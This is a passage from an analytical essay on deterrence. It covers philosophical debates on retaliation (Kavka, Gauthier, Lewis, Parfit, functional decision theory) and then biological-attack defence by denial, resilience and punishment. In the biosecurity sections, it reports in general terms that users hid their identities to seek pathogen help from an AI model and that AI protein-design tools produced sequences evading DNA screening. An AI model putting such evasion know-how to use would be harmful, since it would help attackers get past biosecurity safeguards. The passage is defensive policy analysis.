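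The intention has to be sincere because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. Kavka expected few real situations to meet this condition, since bluffing usually has a good chance of working. For those that do, he argued as follows:

1. It would be wrong to retaliate after an attack.
2. Intending to retaliate would very likely prevent the attack, and probably nothing else would.
3. When enormous harm and injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.
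4. Therefore, it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. If the intention to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 10 percent to 1 percent, it reduces expected deaths from 10 million to 2 million.

The conclusion conflicts with the common belief that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes. Kavka replied that a deterrent intention is unusual because people form it to avoid having to act on it, and it can change an enemy's behaviour even if no one carries it out. The philosopher Anthony Kenny accepted the common belief and concluded that nuclear deterrence was immoral. They disagree about whether an intention can be wrong solely because of the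 act intended, whatever the intention achieves.

Even if forming the intention is right, a good leader may be unable to do it. A leader who disregards conclusive moral reasons against retaliating isn't good, and one who accepts those reasons but is still disposed to retaliate isn't rational. To form the intention, the leader would have to become a worse person, perhaps through re-education that taught them to value revenge above innocent lives. Kavka concluded that it could be right to corrupt oneself. It could also be wrong for an already vengeful leader to reform.

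### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) poses the problem without war or morality. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten the next morning, after which you are free not to drink.

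The offer is harder to accept than it looks, because once the money has arrived, you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you know at midnight that you will change your mind, you do not intend to drink. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill you if you refuse.

Kavka explains that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it, and you can't intend something at will, just as you can't believe something at will.

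Retaliation has the same structure, because all the benefit comes from intending it before an attack and all the harm comes from doing it afterwards. A prime minister who orders retaliation in a letter of last resort partly avoids the puzzle, because a submarine commander will have to carry out the order. The commander still faces the puzzle, and may find no reason to obey once the country is gone.

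### Gauthier's answer and Lewis's reply

David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to derive morality from rational self-interest, argued that retaliation could be rational after all. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument that Gauthier made in 1984. In outline, it is:

1. It is rational to adopt whatever intention best serves one's aims.
2. An intention to retaliate may best serve one's aims, because it may prevent an attack.
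3. It is rational to form an intention only if it would be rational to carry it out.
4. Therefore, if deterrence fails, it is rational to retaliate.

The third premise can also support the opposite conclusion. If retaliation is plainly irrational, then so is forming the intention to retaliate. Mark Vorobej, whose objection MacIntosh discusses, argued that retaliation fails even by Gauthier's own standard, because the most useful disposition is a readiness to retaliate before an attack but a readiness to hold back afterwards. Gauthier answered that a rational person had already allowed for the risk of failure when choosing the policy and so had no reason to reconsider it. MacIntosh finds this unconvincing because the policy might have deterred the attack when the person chose it, but no longer can once the attack has happened.

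Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's reasoning made sense only if some prior commitment guaranteed that the threat would be carried out. A machine could guarantee this, but then nobody would have to make the final choice Gauthier was trying to justify.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, rejected the third premise. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), he reasoned:

1. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts.
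2. Each act should be judged on its own merits.
3. Forming the intention may prevent an attack, while retaliating may only cause useless harm.
4. Therefore, it can be rational to form the intention and irrational to act on it.

Gauthier thought it inconsistent to accept a policy while rejecting the actions it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency in judging the policy right and the retaliation wrong, because they are different things. He admitted that choosing the policy might later cause someone to make the wrong choice and retaliate. He also saw no need for a single verdict on the people who made these choices, whom he would judge both as protectors of their country and as people prepared to commit a massacre.

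Lewis has the stronger argument, because a policy can be worth adopting even if one of its possible results is terrible. But his answer does not help a government that needs its enemy to believe it will retaliate. If everyone agrees that retaliation would be irrational, the government must explain why it would retaliate anyway.

### Parfit and the usefulness of being irrational

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought people could sometimes solve this problem by making themselves irrational. In his example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. If the man obeys, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify him. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane and tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children. Threats no longer work on the man, so the robber's best option is to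 flee.

The man was rational to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit (2001) adds, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, that he might burn his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's theory, even that act would be rational because it comes from a useful disposition.

Parfit's most direct counterexample is set on a desert island. One person enslaves another by threatening to blow up the island with both of them on it. The slave gets free by becoming someone who ignores all threats, a change the enslaver can plainly see. Later, the enslaver forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. In Parfit's view, it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but not to die for a coconut.

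Parfit also held that a deterrent policy requires only the disposition to retaliate, not the act, which is an unwelcome side effect. This supports Lewis, but it shows the danger of solving the credibility problem by changing people's characters, because a leader who became vengeful enough to frighten an enemy would still be vengeful after deterrence had failed.

### Gauthier changes his mind

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence. He still believed that a rational person could have good reason to keep a commitment even when breaking it would benefit them more, but only if keeping it left them better off than if they had never made it.

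Promises often pass this test. Two farmers can agree that one will help with the other's harvest this week in return for help later. The farmer who receives help first would gain by breaking the promise, but keeping it is still better than harvesting alone. Gauthier would also drink the toxin, since getting both a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither.

Threats normally fail the test. In the two-move game, a victim that made a threat, was attacked anyway and then retaliated loses 1,010 units, compared with 1,000 for a victim that never made a threat. Gauthier allowed an exception for threats that belong to a profitable general policy. A firm might rationally punish a competitor for cutting prices, even at a loss, if its policy of doing so had earned more than the punishment cost. The exception did not cover what he called an "apocalyptic threat", which would bring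 utter disaster on the person carrying it out. No earlier benefits could make up for that, so he concluded that a rational person could not sincerely make such a threat.

Gauthier's exception may cover more than he intended. Suppose a nuclear deterrent saved a country from destruction in 1960 and kept it safe for another 40 years before failing. If the further harm from retaliating was smaller than the value of those 40 years, the country would still have done better than if it had never had the policy, so Gauthier's test would seem to permit retaliation. Parfit objected to such reasoning, asking why a person should die for a disposition merely because it once saved their life. Similarly, the country would already have had its 40 years of safety whether or not it retaliated.

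### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the best-known modern defence of commitment. They argue that a decision is the output of a procedure, much as 12 is the output of adding 5 and 7. If someone else can predict that output, the same procedure in effect determines both the prediction and the later act. A rational agent should therefore choose the output with the best overall results, including its effects through other people's predictions.

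Applied to the two-move game, the reasoning is:

1. The attacker decides by predicting whether the victim would retaliate.
2. The prediction depends on the same reasoning the victim would use after an attack.
3. The victim should choose the output of that reasoning that leads to the best overall result.
4. If the output is "retaliate", the attacker holds back and the victim loses nothing. If it is "do nothing", the victim loses 1,000 units.
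5. Therefore, the victim should retaliate if attacked.

A victim that would retaliate has a lower expected loss than one that would do nothing, as long as the attacker predicts the victim's response correctly slightly more than half the time. If the attacker is right 90 percent of the time, a victim that would retaliate faces a 10 percent chance of attack and an expected loss of 101 units, compared with a 90 percent chance and an expected loss of 900 for one that would do nothing.

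Gauthier's 1984 theory required a prior decision to adopt a policy, but functional decision theory does not. Under the latter, a crew that had never thought about retaliation could ask, after the attack, what it would have been best for people like them to decide.

Lewis's objection still applies, because by then the crew knows that the prediction was wrong or that the attacker didn't care. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection in 2019, using the example of someone choosing between two boxes, one of which visibly contains a bomb. Under functional decision theory, it can be rational for that person to take the box with the bomb to save $100, because a nearly perfect predictor would almost never have put a bomb there for someone who would take it. Defenders accept this because people who follow the theory do better on average, but critics answer that the average doesn't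 help the person facing the bomb.

The theory also depends on whether the attacker responds to predictions. If nine out of ten potential attackers would strike regardless, and the tenth could perfectly predict the victim's response, being disposed to retaliate would still reduce the expected loss from 1,000 units to 909. If all ten would strike regardless, it would increase the loss to 1,010. Attackers can also make commitments. If an attacker becomes known for ignoring threats, like Parfit's islander, the victim may do better by giving up retaliation. If both sides commit themselves before learning what the other has done, the attack and the retaliation both happen.

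Much of the disagreement comes down to whether rationality applies to an act or to the policy behind it.

| View | Can it be rational to form the intention? | Is it rational to retaliate if deterrence fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka | It would serve one's aims, but a good and rational person cannot form it | No |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis | Yes | No, if retaliation would be useless |
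| Parfit | Yes, though it may require making oneself irrational | No |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Not for an apocalyptic threat | No |
| Functional decision theory | Yes | Yes, if being disposed to retaliate has the best expected results |

### Leaving something to chance

Governments can make threats that work without settling this dispute. The American economist Thomas Schelling described one solution, "the threat that leaves something to chance", in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If one person in a rowing boat threatens to sink it unless the other rows, the other may not believe the threat. Rocking the boat is more convincing because it creates a real danger without requiring anyone to choose to drown.

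Suppose two countries are disputing territory worth 200 units to the defender and 80 to the attacker, and each would lose 1,000 units in a war. The defender would not deliberately start the war to keep the territory. But it might put its forces on alert, even if this carried a 10 percent chance of accidental war, because the expected loss of 100 is less than 200. The attacker faces the same expected loss over territory worth only 80 to it, so it should back down.

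Deliberately raising the risk of war works as a deterrent only while the defender still has something to protect, because nobody has a reason to do it after civilization is gone. It could be useful during a slow takeover, when a threatened country might raise the risk at each step. Chance may also deter a sudden attack, if the attacker fears that scattered commanders will fire on their own.

### Anger and duty

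A strong enough desire for revenge would make the victim's threat to retaliate credible. If punishing the attacker were worth 20 units to the survivors in the two-move game, retaliating would leave them 10 units better off than doing nothing.

Some philosophers doubt that a rational person could want to retaliate when nothing is left to protect. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon raises the possibility that senseless and destructive revenge might not be a rational aim. MacIntosh thinks that rationality can require people to change what they want, so if preferring retaliation would prevent an attack, they should come to prefer it, and carrying it out would then be rational too. But someone who came to prefer retaliation in order to save lives would have good reason to drop that preference once there were no lives left to save.

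In practice, people do not reason their way into anger. Lewis thought vengefulness was inseparable from love of one's country, since people who love it tend to regard its attackers as enemies. He would not despise soldiers for being vengeful, but he objected that nuclear revenge would mostly harm the wrong people. He wrote that most Soviet citizens obeyed their government out of fear and were its victims.

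Duty could make a crew fire even if its members felt no anger. Lewis pointed out that officers have sworn to obey, that their commander probably knows more than they do, and that following orders is their only hope of acting together. These are good reasons while a commander exists, but a crew with only an old letter would still have its oath without a better-informed superior or anyone to coordinate with.

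An attacker cannot know how strongly these motives would affect a particular crew. That uncertainty helps deterrence, but the motives are hard to control. Angry survivors may accept weak evidence about who was responsible, especially after a pandemic.

### Existential deterrence

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued that uncertainty about nuclear war is itself a powerful deterrent, because nobody can guarantee an attacker that the victim won't use its weapons. He called this "existential deterrence" because it comes from the existence of the weapons rather than from detailed threats or plans. The term is unrelated to existential risk.

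Lewis used the same uncertainty to argue that real nuclear deterrence is not paradoxical. After a large attack, an American president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country would survive, what the winds were doing or whether the enemy had finished attacking. A counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining weapons or stop the war, or it might provoke another strike, so the president could never know that revenge was all it could achieve.

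Lewis concluded that the United States could deter attack well enough by intending to launch only a counterattack that would be right in the circumstances, because even a strike on the enemy's unfired weapons would do terrible damage. He observed that the much smaller American arsenal of the late 1940s had seemed a convincing deterrent to Stalin.

This is a good answer for nuclear war, where a counterattack can target the weapons doing the harm. It is weaker for a pandemic, because missiles cannot stop a virus that is already spreading. A missile strike might prevent a second release or pressure the attacker to share a vaccine, but survivors would need evidence that either was possible.

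A takeover gives the victim the strongest practical reason to retaliate. Suppose retaliation does the victim a further 10 units of harm but has a 5 percent chance of restoring freedom worth 1,000 units. Retaliating is then worth 40 units on average, even to a victim with no interest in revenge. The victor might still deter the victim by threatening something worse than subjugation.

### When the victim is humanity

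Retaliation after an attack on civilization might kill some of the last people alive, whereas a war between states may leave most of the world's people alive even if both sides are destroyed. If the attacker had protected its own population, its country might also have the only working hospitals, factories and seed stores. Destroying them could cause human extinction when humanity might otherwise have recovered.

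Kavka's defence of deterrent intentions doesn't extend to this case. One of his conditions is that retaliation should do no more than roughly the same harm as the attack. If the attack left survivors and retaliation killed them, humanity could lose its whole future.

A threat might still be justified if it made the attack much less likely. Suppose that without a threat there is a 2 percent chance of an attack, which would carry a 10 percent risk of extinction. The total risk of extinction is then 0.2 percent. A threat of retaliation cuts the chance of an attack to 1 percent, but if the threat fails, retaliation raises the risk of extinction to 40 percent. The total risk is now 0.4 percent, twice what it was without the threat. To reduce the total risk, the threat would have to cut the chance of an attack by more than three-quarters.

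Lewis's complaint about punishing the wrong people also becomes more serious. The attacker's compatriots would be among the victims of the attack, and many might have known nothing about the plan. After a pandemic released by a small group, there might be no guilty population to punish. The submarine crew would be deciding for survivors in every country, almost none of whom had authorized it to risk their lives.

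People who believe that the guilty deserve punishment could still favour a narrow strike on the leaders responsible, or their capture and trial, neither of which would require killing the survivors around them. The case for wider retaliation is strongest against a takeover that would otherwise be permanent, because some people would consider endless subjugation as bad as extinction. But those living under the new ruler might disagree, and if enough of them survived, later generations might find a way to free themselves.

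Governments could adopt Lewis's rule and intend only the retaliation that would be right at the time, while letting enemies fear something worse. Kavka worried that leaks would expose such a bluff, but a prime minister's handwritten letter in a submarine's safe is unusually hard to leak. A letter secretly ordering the crew to hold fire would deter as well as one ordering retaliation, unless potential attackers concluded that any decent prime minister would order the crew to hold fire.

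## Whether denial can do the work alone

Denial relies on obstacles put in place before an attack begins, so it does not require a surviving government, a known culprit, a decision to retaliate or a crew willing to fire. It therefore avoids most of the weaknesses of punishment, and some specialists would rely on it almost entirely against biological weapons.

Whether denial is enough on its own depends on whether it is meant to persuade people that an attack is not worth attempting or to stop those who attempt one anyway, which Snyder calls defence. The same stockpile or air filter may serve both purposes, but it has to perform much better to persuade a determined attacker than to stop most attacks.

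### Dissuading attackers and stopping them

Take an attacker who fears no punishment and loses nothing by holding back. An attempt costs *I*, success is worth *V*, and the attacker puts the chance of success at π. The attempt is worthwhile if π*V* is greater than *I*, so denial dissuades this attacker only if

π < I / V

Suppose an attacker must give up 1 unit of value to make an attempt. A government that would gain 20 units from success holds back if it thinks its chance of success is below 5 percent, while a zealot who values success at 10,000 units holds back only if the chance seems below 1 in 10,000. Even a defence that stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts would not deter this zealot.

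Nobody can estimate such small chances well. A zealot studying a country's defences could not tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of success from a 1 in 100,000 chance, and wishful thinking would favour the higher figure. Denial therefore works against zealots mostly by stopping their attacks rather than by discouraging them. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993 and harmed nobody, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. The cult went on to use sarin, even though that failure was better evidence that an attack might not work than any government announcement could have been.

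Increasing the resources an attempt requires also helps. If the zealot needs ten times the money, time and helpers, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000. That is still very low, but the zealot may no longer have enough resources to make an attempt, however much they want to.

Punishment greatly reduces how much denial is needed to deter an attacker who has something to lose. If the attacker also loses *D* when an attempt fails, rearranging the earlier threshold formula shows that the attacker holds back when π, the chance of success, is below (*I* + *D*) / (*V* + *D*). The table gives this threshold for each attacker, with *I* again set to 1 unit.

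| Gain from success | No punishment for failure | Failure costs a further 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 84% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Mediocre defences can dissuade a government that expects punishment if its attack fails. Without that threat, defences must stop at least 95 percent of its attempts to dissuade it. Giving up punishment therefore weakens deterrence most against states, which are also the attackers best able to get past the defences. The middle column applies to a zealot who fears nothing, whatever governments threaten.

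Deterring attacks and defending against them also conflict over secrecy, because publicizing defenses such as shelters can discourage some attackers but help determined ones learn about them. *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (Parthemore and Weber, 2021) describes the Able Response exercises, in which, from 2011 to 2015, the United States and South Korea rehearsed their response to a North Korean biological attack. The exercises were partly meant to make North Korea doubt that an attack would be worthwhile. To limit what determined attackers learn from such displays, a government can, for example, announce that it tests sewage for new diseases but not name the sites.

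### Keeping the means out of reach

The earliest chance to stop a pandemic attack is before anyone has the pathogen. An attacker needs to know what to make, how to make it and where to get the materials.

Knowledge is the hardest of these to control, because nobody can take back a discovery once it is public. Esvelt has proposed an international ban, modelled on the nuclear test ban, on experiments that would show which viruses could cause a pandemic. This would deny attackers a list of candidate viruses, but it would not remove what scientists have already published, and a state with its own researchers could secretly ignore the ban.

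AI has made practical skill easier to acquire. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, report that AI models now outperform experts on tests of troubleshooting laboratory work. A model that can give specialist advice removes an obstacle that stopped many earlier amateurs. The companies that run these models can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious users. According to Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The disclosure shows that a company can catch some such users, but not what share it catches. Companies also cannot watch people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

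Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic also withholds protein design and other research biology from general users of its most capable model. The company chose these measures itself, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) found that the United States had no mandatory federal framework for testing AI models for biological risk before release.

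Materials are easier to control, because an attacker who does not have a virus may need to have its DNA made. Cost is no longer a serious barrier. Scharfman and Strahle put the cost of synthesizing a pathogen at under $100,000, citing Canadian researchers who rebuilt an extinct relative of smallpox from mail-order DNA. But many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and investigate any match.

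That method works only for threats on the list. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used open-source protein-design software to produce variants of dangerous sequences that differed enough from the originals that existing screening tools did not reliably catch them. The researchers then helped fix the gap, which is encouraging, but they were looking for it and did not want to exploit it. The think tank CSIS, in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, calls fixed lists insufficient and says efforts to widen them are still at an early stage.

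One remedy is to screen DNA sequences for what they do instead of their exact order of bases. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend this, along with mandatory checks on customers. They would also apply these rules to benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory print DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Their recommendations are a fair guide to what the United States still lacked in August 2026.

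All these controls are much better at stopping amateurs than at stopping governments. A state can train its own scientists and build its own synthesizers, and it may already hold samples of dangerous pathogens.

### Containing a disease after its release

If an attacker gets past those checkpoints, denial requires stopping the disease from doing what the attacker wanted. The broadest measures work without anyone knowing which disease to expect.

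For example, laboratories can detect a disease that nobody has seen before. Most diagnostic tests look for a particular known disease, but a laboratory can also sequence all the genetic material in a sewage sample and search for fragments that become more common roughly exponentially. Any disease spreading widely through a population grows this way at first, so its sequence stands out.

Suppose infections double every three days. A system that raises the alarm when one person in 10,000 is infected, instead of one in 100, gives between six and seven doublings of extra warning, or about 20 days. For a Stealth disease that doubles every three months, the same improvement gives about 20 months. Untargeted sequencing is therefore most valuable against attacks that doctors would be slowest to notice, although it contributes to denial only if a government acts on the warning.

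Protective equipment for essential workers addresses the danger that supplies of food, water and power will stop. A well-fitting respirator filters out airborne particles whether the germ is natural, engineered or unknown. Esvelt estimates that essential workers make up 4.6 percent of the US population, which is about 16 million people. If a suitable reusable respirator cost $200, equipping them all would cost about $3 billion. Many workers might still stay at home for fear of infecting their families, so a government might have to protect their households too. At an average of two and a half people per household, the cost would rise to about $8 billion.

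Those sums are small for a national defence programme. Getting the equipment within workers' reach before the outbreak and persuading them to trust it is harder than paying for it. Workers who have never tried on a respirator may be unwilling to risk their lives by relying on one during a pandemic.

Cleaning indoor air protects people who take no precautions. Ventilation and filters remove airborne germs, and ultraviolet light can inactivate them. One type, far-UVC, appears to do this without harming people in the room.

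How much clean indoor air achieves depends on where people catch the disease. If each infected person would normally infect three others, measures have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections to make the outbreak shrink. Suppose 60 percent of infections happen in public buildings and the rest at home. Even with perfectly clean air in every public building, each case would still cause 1.2 more, so the outbreak would keep growing, though far more slowly. If each case would normally infect ten others, it would still infect four. Stopping either outbreak would also require respirators, isolation or treatment. Clean air would do little against a disease that spread by touch or through insects.

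CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reported after a biosecurity workshop that the technologies for strong deterrence and defence were "now largely available" but that no country had yet combined them into a layered system. Scharfman and Strahle similarly think that people are still needed to set priorities and deploy the equipment. An attack in 2026 would meet only the defences that already exist, so the case for denial currently depends on defences that governments could build but haven't.

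### The case for relying on denial

Christine Parthemore and Andy Weber, who both worked on biological defence at the Pentagon, argue that with early warning and enough investment, a government could make biological attacks so ineffective that nobody would attempt them. Writing in 2021, just after the United States had handled a pandemic badly, they maintained that the country's failures were political and that its technology had done well. South Korea developed a diagnostic test in two weeks. An American vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month, and discovery, testing and approval took about 11 more months, when they usually take ten years or longer.

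The vaccine record is impressive, but vaccines alone would be too slow against a fast pandemic. If a disease spread as quickly as Omicron, a vaccine that took a year would protect the survivors but would not prevent the attack from succeeding. Respirators and clean air would first have to slow the spread. Parthemore and Weber's argument is stronger for anthrax, which does not pass from person to person. Antibiotics, masks and prior vaccination could prevent most of the deaths from an anthrax attack, but such an attack could not end civilization even without these defenses.

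Their plan also depends on steady political support. They concede that denial will be credible only if Americans and their leaders unite against biological threats, and they complain that the Biden administration's first defence budget cut the Pentagon's main programme for reducing those threats abroad by nearly 45 percent. Missiles need maintenance too, but a rival can see that a country has them. It can't see in advance whether the public would wear masks in another outbreak, and might reasonably judge that from how people behaved in the last one.

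Parthemore and Weber would also end the American policy of using nuclear weapons to deter biological attacks, which they consider risky and less effective than denial. Ending it would not mean relying on denial alone. They list "the risk of retaliation" among the things that should discourage an anthrax attack, and a country that gives up nuclear threats can still retaliate with conventional weapons and sanctions. In the earlier table, a government that gains 20 units if its attack succeeds and loses 100 if it fails would not attack if its chance of success were below 84 percent. If milder punishment reduces the loss to 30 units, defenders must keep that chance below 62 percent, which is still much easier than keeping it below 5 percent, as they must when there is no punishment.

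Esvelt's case for denial is narrower because it concerns zealots. He thinks only proof that their attack was certain to fail could deter them. The calculation suggests that few would give up, because the evidence would have to rule out even a tiny chance of success. But defences good enough to provide such evidence would also stop nearly every attack, so it would matter much less whether zealots believed the evidence.

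Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced technology, has discussed a more ambitious goal: a world immune to pandemics. In such a world π would be close to zero for any disease, and denial would serve both of its purposes without help. But getting there could take decades, and a zealot who saw the defences improving would have a reason to hurry. If the chance of success is 5 percent today and will be 0.01 percent in 20 years, an attacker who waits gives up almost all of it. Other ways of discouraging or catching attackers would be most useful while the defences are still being built.

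### Doubts about denial alone

American defence researchers have argued that denial needs support. In March 2026, the National Defense University released a framework for deterring biological weapons, based on original research, interviews and two workshops held in 2025. Its researchers warn that the Defense Department cannot deter biological threats alone, because other parts of the government have much of the necessary expertise.

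Diane DiEuliis, who co-wrote the framework, went further two weeks later in the essay with James Giordano, which called denial "by itself insufficient" against biological threats. They object that denial is reactive. Even the best detection system may miss a new agent, and drugs and vaccines take time to develop, produce and distribute. In the meantime, armed forces may be too ill to fight and a government may lose control. They add that as more people gain the ability to make biological weapons, the number of possible attacks will exceed what any purely defensive system can handle.

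They would add two kinds of action against weapons programmes before an attack. *Disruption* interferes with a particular programme, for example by intercepting equipment, imposing sanctions or attacking its computers. *Diminishment* reduces a rival's capacity over time by limiting its access to specialized materials, high-containment laboratory equipment and foreign expertise. They also want clear policies on how the United States would respond to an attack by diplomatic, economic or military means.

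Part of this dispute is about what "denial" means. DiEuliis and Giordano use the word mainly for medical countermeasures, surveillance and dealing with an attack's consequences. In the broader sense that comes from Snyder, intercepting a shipment of laboratory equipment is also denial, because it makes the attack more likely to fail, and it raises the attacker's costs as well. Much of what they want to add to denial is therefore also denial, but at an earlier stage. Only their demand for credible responses and the harm done by sanctions involve punishment.

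Early action to disrupt a weapons programme requires intelligence about which laboratory is hiding it, whereas an air filter works against any airborne disease, whoever released it. DiEuliis and Giordano acknowledge that badly judged pressure could drive such programmes further into hiding or obstruct useful research. Visa limits and export controls would restrict thousands of honest scientists for every weapon-maker they hindered.

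In an August 2026 report, RAND researchers proposed nine measures against biological attacks that use AI and examined which attackers each measure would stop. According to Axios, the measures manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. The researchers count preparedness for an outbreak as a form of deterrence. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that most dangerous thresholds in AI-assisted biology "have not yet been crossed". In September, Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for building the layered defence before those thresholds are crossed, noting that scientists had recently used AI to produce novel viruses.

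According to ScholarPeer, the RAND team sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly equipped individual or small group to a state with research nearly as advanced as America's. No single measure works well against all six. Cutting off information and materials may stop the individual, but it mostly cannot stop a state programme, so governments have to deter the state instead. Some groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

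The report gives good support for combining denial with other forms of deterrence, but it has limits. It covers only events roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse. By reported deaths, that threshold is about 70 million, far short of the end of civilization. The report also concentrates on stopping a release and has less on respirators and clean air, which could matter most if a release succeeded. Several of the nine measures would be less effective if the United States adopted them alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

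### Whether resilience is something new

In the Harvard study, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a third approach, "deterrence by resilience". They consider both punishment and denial increasingly inadequate against biological weapons. They would instead reduce the effects of an attack and speed up recovery, so that adversaries lose confidence that an attack will succeed, spread or bring any strategic benefit. Their proposals include nationwide disease monitoring and a reserve of private laboratories and factories, modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines commit aircraft for military use in emergencies.

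The usual definition of deterrence by denial already covers attackers who expect to gain little because their attack would have little effect. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude otherwise because they define denial more narrowly, as keeping an adversary from obtaining weapons or achieving its objectives with them. Their framework also includes better attribution, which helps governments punish attackers as well as expose them. The framework is better understood as a broad programme of denial with some punishment than as an alternative to both.

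The emphasis on recovery is still useful because faster recovery reduces what an attacker gains from success, even if defenders can't stop any attacks. Suppose a government thinks it has a 5 percent chance of causing a rival's lasting collapse by releasing a disease, and it values that collapse at 100 units. The attempt is worth 5 units and costs 1, so the government goes ahead. If the rival could recover within months, success might be worth only 10 units. The attempt would then be worth half a unit, less than it costs, even though the release was just as likely to succeed.

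Some attackers would gain even if their victims recovered. A government that wanted to seize a neighbour's territory might need American forces to be ill for only two months, and a full recovery by the end of the year would come too late to stop it. DiEuliis and Giordano's worry about the interval before countermeasures arrive applies here too. A zealot who wanted to end industrial society permanently would gain nothing from a temporary breakdown, but one who wanted as many deaths as possible might be satisfied with 50 million, however well the survivors rebuilt.

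Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also describe biology as a field in which the attacker has the advantage, because germs copy themselves while defence is scattered, expensive and slow to react. Their description gives less reason to hope that adversaries will lose confidence. If attacking is getting easier faster than defending is, a country could spend heavily on resilience and still look more vulnerable each year. Scharfman and Strahle see reason to expect this because AI can improve the design of a pathogen quickly, while air filters and factories still take time to build.

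Unlike missiles, resilience is useful even if no one ever plans an attack. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite at least seven million reported deaths from COVID-19 and an International Monetary Fund estimate of $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. Measures that reduced the economic loss from another such pandemic by 1 percent would save $138 billion, many times the cost of respirators for every essential worker in the United States. Governments therefore have a strong reason to invest in resilience even before they know how many attackers it would deter.

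### Attempts that get through

Even excellent defences can fail if enough people test them. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 percent. With 20 attempts, it is 18 percent, so deterring 80 of the 100 attackers removes most of the danger. Improving the defences until only 0.2 percent of attempts get through would have almost the same effect, even with all 100 attempts. Doing both would reduce the chance to about 4 percent. Because the effects of deterrence and defence multiply in this example, a country with good defences still has reason to care how many people attack it.

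It also matters which attackers a government deters. Suppose the 100 attempts consist of five by states, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and 95 by amateurs, each with a 0.1 percent chance. The average is still about 1 percent, but the chance of at least one success is now 70 percent. Deterring all 95 amateurs would lower that chance only to 67 percent, while deterring the five states would lower it to 9 percent.

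These numbers are invented, and no state is known to want the end of civilization, but the example shows why RAND's distinction is important. Threats of retaliation work best against the attackers that defences are least able to stop. If governments abandoned punishment because it cannot deter zealots, they would also lose its deterrent effect on the attackers most likely to succeed.

The assumption of independence can fail in either direction. At one extreme, the 1 percent might be the chance that the defences have a flaw that lets every attacker through. The chance of disaster is then 1 percent whether one person tries or 100 do, so deterring 80 of the 100 makes no difference and only finding the flaw helps.

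At the other extreme, attackers learn from one another. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a commentary on a RAND analysis, notes that attackers can fail and try again, while a single pathogen that slips past the defenders could cause a global catastrophe. If the chance of success starts at 1 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 33 percent, compared with 18 percent if it stays at 1 percent per attempt. Defenders can learn too if they notice failed attempts and share what they find. But a DNA supplier may see one odd order and an AI company one odd set of questions, and neither may think it worth reporting. The RAND team therefore proposes pooling such signs.

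Layers of defence raise the same problem. Three layers that each miss 20 percent of attacks let only 0.8 percent through if their failures are independent. If two of the layers always fail together, 4 percent get through. This could easily happen if DNA screening and disease tests both relied on lists of known pathogens, because one newly designed pathogen would defeat both. Untargeted sequencing and respirators do not depend on a list, so adding them would help more than another list-based check.

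### Denial against a takeover

Denying a global takeover means preventing any single actor from gaining control that everyone else is powerless to resist. MAIM would do this through sabotage, and its critics at RAND would do it by making countries harder to disarm. Governments can also spread power within their own borders, so that nobody can command the armed forces, the electricity supply and most of the country's computing power by capturing one office or computer system.

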